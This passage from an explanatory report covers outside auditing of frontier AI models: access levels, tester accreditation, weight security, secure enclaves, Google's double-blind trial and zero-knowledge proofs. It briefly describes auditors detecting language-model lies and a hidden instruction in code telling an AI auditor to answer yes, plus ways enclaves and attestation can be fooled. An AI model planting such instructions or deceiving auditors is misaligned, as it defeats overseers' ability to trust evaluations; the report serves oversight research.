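A single level can also be misleading. In the OpenAI inquiry, METR didn't have even black-box access to the main model, yet it read more than a thousand transcripts of raw reasoning. The levels were designed for testing dangerous capabilities, and investigators looking into an incident may need logs more than the model. A developer's report would be more useful if it described the three aspects separately.

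### How much access an audit needs

Auditors may be able to make up for limited access with more queries or more computing. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested this in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* by training small neural networks as auditors. The researchers varied how much of a model each auditor could access, how many queries it could make and how large the auditor was.

The first task was to estimate whether a classifier, a program that sorts cases into two categories, treated two groups of people differently on average. The answer depends only on the classifier's outputs. With larger auditors, raising the number of queries per estimate from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Seeing the classifier's internals reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03.

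The second task was to catch a dishonest developer that had secretly substituted the classifier's answer to a different question. The score is the probability that the auditor rates a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing scores 0.5. Auditors that saw only the final answers scored about 0.5 however many queries they made. Full access to the internals raised the average to roughly 0.7. A developer can easily swap the answer, but it is harder to fake all the steps that led to it.

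For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used four openly available language models and a collection of their replies, some of them lies. Nearly all the benefit of access came from the layer of internal activations closest to the output:

- With 3,000 example replies but no internal activations, the auditor scored 0.90.
- With 100 replies and one layer, it scored 0.92.
- With 3,000 replies and one layer, it scored 0.98.

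A developer that wanted to protect its weights could therefore give the auditor most of what it needed for this task by supplying activations from one layer. But in Mistral's model, one of the four, activations kept becoming more informative in deeper layers. The auditors also did much worse on kinds of lie they had not seen in training. With full access and all the data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and more data sometimes made it worse. An auditor looking for an unfamiliar kind of deception would probably score closer to the lower figure.

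Computing power had little effect on lie detection in the study by Goyal and colleagues, but METR may still have needed its computing credits. The study measured computing power by the size of the auditor, which had at most 30,000 adjustable numbers in this task, whereas METR needed computing power to read enormous transcripts. The study did not test access to the weights themselves or to training data. Its charts show the best of 64 attempts on the test data, so a real auditor with one attempt may do worse, although a better-designed auditor might do more with the same access.

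### Rival designs for accrediting testers

Nobody has yet settled who should accredit these testers. Brundage and colleagues start with how much confidence an audit can justify, which they divide into four AI Assurance Levels. At the first level, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. The second requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the organisation. At the fourth, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them in any way that mattered. In January 2026, they described the first level as the peak of current practice and considered the top two not yet feasible. METR's autumn work at Anthropic looks closer to the second level, although its scope was narrow.

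The proposed accreditation programme would have tiers and specialties, much as a carbon verifier needs a separate scope for oil refining. Above it would be an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body modelled on the board that inspects American financial auditors. The government would approve its standards, and it could revoke accreditation. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties and observe a waiting period when moving to or from a developer.

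The financial board is an awkward model because its staff leaked inspection plans to KPMG. However, KPMG wanted the plans because the board had kept finding faults in its audits, so the inspections were working. A new body for AI would also have to recruit from the few organisations and companies it was meant to police. The waiting periods address this problem but make hiring harder. Staff of METR and Apollo Research, who helped write the proposal, know what testers need but would also be subject to the system.

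The auditor of auditors would not by itself stop developers from choosing and paying their testers, though Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay them. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a clearinghouse that would accredit testers, assign them to developers and pay them. This is similar to the system that led auditors to report pollution more honestly in the Gujarat trial.

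As with random assignment elsewhere, developers could not choose who saw their secrets. If the clearinghouse drew one of three testers at random every year, a developer would have shown its secrets to an average of 2.95 of them after ten years. Longer assignments would help, as would a right to object to a tester for good reason. It would also be safer to have a separate body accredit testers, so that the organisation assigning the work did not decide who was qualified to do it.

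Governments could instead employ the testers themselves, as they employ inspectors for drug factories. Civil servants with a legal right of entry would not need an invitation from the developer, and in the United States they could go to prison for leaking a trade secret. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments alone have the expertise, capacity and agility to do this, and vacancies at the FDA's offices in India and China suggest that inspectorates can struggle to recruit. The European Commission's approach is to appoint outside experts while keeping control of their access.

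The same testers may work with both governments and developers. METR already gives technical help to the EU's AI Office and works with the UK institute, while developers give it access and free tokens. If it applied to become one of the Commission's experts, its recent contracts with developers would count against it.

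## Technical trials of testing weights without handing them over

A stolen copy of a model's weights works as soon as the thief loads it onto suitable computers, whereas a rival that steals a drug recipe still needs a factory, trained staff and a regulator's approval before it can sell anything. The thief can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the owner cannot recall the copy. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Double Blind Evals* that they knew of no outside evaluator that had received an unencrypted copy of frontier weights just so that it could keep its test questions secret, though some evaluators get direct access for other kinds of test.

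The size of the weights gives the developer some protection. A model with 744 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 744 gigabytes. At 1 gigabit a second, a thief could copy it in about 1 hour 40 minutes. At 10 megabits a second, the copy would take about a week, which gives the developer much longer to notice. A developer can therefore protect weights by limiting how much data leaves the machines that hold them. A tester limited to 10 megabytes a day could take out thousands of test scores but would need about 200 years to copy the model.

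The limit has to cover activations too. Suppose each of a model's 80 layers produces 6,000 two-byte numbers for every token. The activations for 775,000 tokens, roughly the text of six novels, would take up as much space as the model. A tester who studies activations would have to analyse them on the protected machines and take away only summaries. A limit on volume also doesn't protect small secrets, since a description of the model's architecture may fit on a few pages.

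### Security levels for weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, defines five security levels by the kinds of attackers each should usually stop.

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations |
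| SL5 | The most capable state agencies in their top-priority operations |

An outside tester with access to weights poses much the same risk as an employee, so a developer that admits one arguably needs at least SL3.

Developers have adopted RAND's terms more readily than they have made detailed commitments. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), Google DeepMind's safety framework refers to RAND's levels 2 to 4 but does not list the measures for reaching them, because the company expects those measures to change substantially. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first version of a standard for the highest level. RAND has outlined ways to enforce security standards, from self-regulation to a government regime for high-risk developers.

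*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported study for the defence institute RUSI, identifies seven risks of outside access. One is theft. The others include reconstructing a model's capabilities without stealing it, bypassing its safeguards and keeping access after the test has ended, and a developer still has to deal with them even if it keeps its weights on its own machines.

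### Testing on the developer's machines

The simplest way to avoid moving the weights is to bring the tester to them. The developer loads the model onto its own machines, the tester runs her programs there, and staff check what she takes away. The public has to trust her account of the results. She has to trust the developer not to read her questions and to load the model it really uses. She could partly check which model was loaded by putting the same questions to the public version, but only if the model has been released.

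Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, preferred on-site testing but considered it unfeasible at the time. METR has since worked inside several companies, so on-site testing is feasible for some tests. But *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that most outside evaluators still have no access to developers' live internal systems.

Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive information to only part of an audit team, or having an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to share. An AI summary protects the details, but the auditors need a way to check that it leaves out nothing important.

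### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is hardware that runs a computation so that even the machine's operator cannot read what is inside. Anthropic explains in a white paper that the core of the operating system cannot read the enclave's memory, and that the hardware disables debugging tools that could otherwise watch the program. Trask and colleagues describe how a developer and a tester can use one:

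1. The chip's manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a signing key. The manufacturer publishes certificates so that anyone can check whether a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory.
3. As each layer of software loads, the machine computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs a report of these hashes. This signed report is called a remote attestation.
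4. The developer and the tester each compare the hashes with those of the software they agreed to run. Each also supplies a random number that the report must include, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
5. If everything matches, the developer sends the weights and the tester sends her questions, both encrypted. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

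The hashes are of little use unless both sides know which software they identify. Ideally, the developers publish the source code in a form that always compiles to an identical program. Anyone can then rebuild it and compare hashes, so one honest person who finds a mismatch can expose a substitution.

Both sides still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, whose lowest-level software is secret, and assume that the manufacturer will not collude with the company operating the machine. Whoever rents the enclave has no special access to its contents but can switch it off, so a developer that rented it could stop a test that was going badly.

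According to an article in Lawfare, code has an advantage over human inspectors because everyone involved can examine every byte of it. But the code that runs a frontier model is often a trade secret too. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list. These functions can, for example, add two tables of numbers, but they cannot send data out of the enclave.

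Attestation can also identify the weights if the agreed program computes their hash. That proves which weights ran in the test, but not which ones the developer's customers use. A developer could prove both by serving customers from enclaves as well. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing such a service (Miller, 2026, *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*), though such services exist mainly to protect users' prompts.

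### Google's double-blind trial

In August 2026 Google announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary frontier-class model, in Isaac, Messing and Lum's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026). The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from an older generation. One tester, a research institute called AVERI that Brundage leads, used questions about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. MLCommons, an industry consortium, supplied these questions from a reserve set that no model had processed. The other tester, Singapore's AI safety institute, used its own private questions about harmful content in Singapore's context.

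The AVERI test ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither tester could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers. OpenMined, a non-profit, developed PySyft, the software that coordinated the exchange.

The arrangement protected Google better than it protected the testers. The usual argument for enclaves assumes that the machine's operator is a separate company, but here Google owned both the model and the cloud. Trask and colleagues also acknowledge three technical gaps:

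- Rebuilding the model's software from open-source parts would have taken too much engineering work, so AVERI could not inspect all the code that handled its questions.
- Outsiders could not reproduce every build of the enclave's operating system, because the builds require private signing keys.
- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

AVERI accepted the arrangement knowing that it could not inspect all the code. If another company had run the cloud, the testers would have depended less on Google, but Google would have had to send its weights outside its own data centres.

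The questions stayed secret during the trial, but the testers had only black-box access to the model. The partners published their method but no score, according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

Even so, it went further than a 2024 rehearsal by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. The rehearsal used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset, so neither side had a real secret to protect. Once the model and data were in the enclave, the evaluation took under two hours, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025). OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes the main question as whether organisations could, in practice, agree on what to run together. Two years later, Trask and colleagues still found that legal agreements and code review slowed the work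 more than the enclave did.

### Looking inside a 744-billion-parameter model

Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, used an enclave to examine the internals of a much larger model, GLM-5.1, which is openly available and has about 744 billion parameters. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe the trial in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, a paper for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave service. Pour Demain ran the model on eight Nvidia H200 chips and used vllm-lens, a tool from the UK's AI Security Institute. The tool attaches small programs called hooks to the model, which copy out its activations as each layer runs.

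The trial also demonstrated controls on who could use the system and what data could leave it. Besides reading activations, testers using Pour Demain's full design could change them to see how the model's behaviour changed, track which specialised parts of the model handled a question, or measure how strongly each part of a question influenced the answer.

With the hooks attached, GLM-5.1 took 33% longer to run inside the enclave than outside it. The slowdown reached 38%, apparently for a different model. Without the hooks, the enclave slowed GLM-5.1 by only 6.7%.

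Most of the difference comes from how the main processor directs the graphics chips. It normally records the hundreds of operations needed to produce a token, then replays them with one instruction. The hooks cannot run during a replay, so the processor must send each operation separately. In an enclave it must also encrypt this traffic, so the extra messages add more delay. The table gives McCann-Sayles and Verma's timings for what seems to be the other model.

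| Set-up | Outside an enclave | Inside an enclave | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 0.445 seconds | 0.494 seconds | 11% |
| No replay, no hooks | 1.589 seconds | 2.114 seconds | 33% |
| No replay, with hooks | 1.567 seconds | 2.168 seconds | 38% |

The 33–38% figure leaves out most of the time added by examining the model. Using the hooks inside an enclave took almost five times as long as normal operation outside one, mainly because turning off replay is slow even without an enclave. That may be acceptable for a test lasting a few days, but probably not for monitoring a model in daily use. McCann-Sayles and Verma think software could reduce the slowdown by turning off replay only for the layers under examination.

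GLM-5.1's weights were already public, so no developer had to decide whether to trust the system with secret weights. The reported results cover speed and feasibility, but not whether a determined tester could extract the weights. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, which proposes a similar design, judges enclaves ready for use but says that the layer giving testers controlled access to a model's internals still needs to be built and tested.

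The accounts of these trials come largely from organisations with an interest in enclaves. Tinfoil and Google sell enclave services, and OpenMined develops the software. Alejandro Tlaie Boria, who did the research at Pour Demain, moved to OpenMined in September 2026, according to OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* (2026). Pour Demain and OpenMined scheduled an event in Brussels that November to propose a European pilot, with staff from the EU's AI Office on the panel. A pilot with a developer's secret weights would be a stronger test, especially if somebody independent tried to steal them.

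Speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle for long. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) found that tuning made a newer generation of chips run models almost as fast with protection as without it. The choice of chips may be a bigger problem. In the newsletter article *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, elsiejang1 notes that Anthropic uses chips from several makers and that Google's own AI chips did not yet support this protection. A developer might therefore have to adapt its model to different hardware for the test.

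Academic researchers have also experimented with what an enclave outputs. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype that runs safety benchmarks in an enclave and publishes signed results, so readers need not rely entirely on the tester's word. In *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), an AI auditor inside an enclave reads secret code and answers questions about it with only yes or no. A hundred answers reveal at most 100 bits, far too little to reconstruct a large program. The owner could hide an instruction in the code telling the auditor to answer yes, but the instruction would appear in the auditor's signed transcript.

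### How enclaves fail

An attacker can sometimes learn an enclave's secrets without breaking its encryption, by measuring how long its calculations take or how much power they use. Roche used a similar method against Infineon's security chips. Other attacks require physical access to the machine. In 2025 academic researchers showed that inexpensive equipment placed between a server's processor and its memory could extract the keys used to sign attestations. With such a key, an attacker could make an unprotected machine look like a genuine enclave.

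According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), designers of newer enclaves have traded some resistance to physical attack for speed. Users therefore depend partly on whoever guards the building. A developer hosting the enclave could attack the tester's questions, and a tester hosting it could attack the weights. A neutral data centre would reduce both risks but require both sides to trust a third party.

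ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, concludes that enclaves alone are not enough to secure an entire system. The security firm CENSUS examined the same family of cloud machines that Google used in its trial. Its *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* confirms that the basic attestation and isolation worked as intended, but reports that reviewers could not get the source code for some of the firmware they had to trust.

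Data can also leak before it reaches an enclave or after it leaves. In 2026 a security researcher planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. A marketplace for AI services then disconnected three providers, apparently including one that runs models only in enclaves, according to Miller. This is a good reason to check the whole route that a tester's questions take, although it does not establish that anyone broke into an enclave.

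### Proofs that do not depend on a chip

A zero-knowledge proof could show that a specific model gave a specific answer, without anyone needing to trust a chip manufacturer. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then runs the model on a question and produces a mathematical proof that the committed weights gave the answer. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights, and faking one should be computationally infeasible if the mathematics is sound.

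The proof covers only the calculation, not whether the question was a good test or whether customers get the same model. In the ordinary version, the developer runs the model and therefore sees the question, so the tester cannot keep her benchmark secret as she can with an enclave.

These proofs have also been slow to produce. A 2024 system called zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, a calculation that normally takes a fraction of a second. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* treats zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback "if and when they mature". Its main plan is to keep tamper-evident records of what the computers did and check a random sample by repeating the calculations on isolated machines. If 2% of the records were false, checking 150 would give about a 95% chance of catching at least one. The isolated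 machines would need a copy of the model's weights, so this method still requires a secure place to keep one.

### Confirming a warhead without revealing its design

Arms-control researchers have worked on a similar problem for decades. An inspector wants to confirm that an object awaiting dismantlement is a real nuclear warhead, but its owner cannot let her learn how it works. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) considers ways states could verify agreements on AI, including confidential computing, the technology behind secure enclaves.

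An information barrier is a sealed system that measures an object but hides the measurements from the inspector. Its detectors might check whether the object contains plutonium, whether the plutonium is suitable for weapons and whether its mass exceeds an agreed amount. A simple computer compares the results with these criteria and turns on a green or red light. In 2000, American scientists demonstrated such a system to Russian officials at Los Alamos, using a real plutonium weapon component.

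Both sides still have to trust the equipment. The owner worries that it may secretly store measurements, while the inspector worries that it may indicate a pass whatever it measures. One solution is to build several identical systems and let the inspector randomly choose one to use and another to take apart. Testers of AI models could treat enclave hardware the same way, although a modern processor would be much harder to examine than a simple detector.

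Britain and Norway rehearsed a full inspection in Norway in 2009. Norwegians played the state with nuclear weapons, British participants played the inspectors, and a radioactive cobalt source stood in for the warhead's plutonium. The exercise suggested that inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons could take part without learning design secrets. But a passing test result did not show where the object had come from, so the inspectors also needed seals and cameras to track it.

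In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a zero-knowledge test for nuclear warheads that never records the secret measurements. The owner first secretly loads each detector with a count, chosen so that neutrons passing through a genuine warhead should bring every detector to the same total, say 1,000. The inspector then fires neutrons through the object at the detectors. If a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons reach one detector, the owner loads that detector with 700. A fake that let 400 through would bring the total to 1,100. With a genuine warhead, every detector shows about 1,000, so the inspector learns nothing about the design.

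The owner could try to cheat by loading the detectors to match a fake. To prevent this, the inspector also has a reference warhead and chooses at random which set of detectors to use on which object. A false set has a 50% chance of being used on the genuine reference, where it would give the wrong total. After five rounds, the owner would have about a 3% chance of escaping detection. Princeton researchers tested the physical principle in 2016 with arrangements of metal cubes, and the detectors could distinguish patterns without recording the patterns themselves.

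The method requires a genuine warhead as a reference, which inspectors might get by picking one at random from missiles already in service. A tester could similarly check that a developer had supplied its real model by picking at random one of the machines serving customers and comparing the hash of its weights with the hash from the test.
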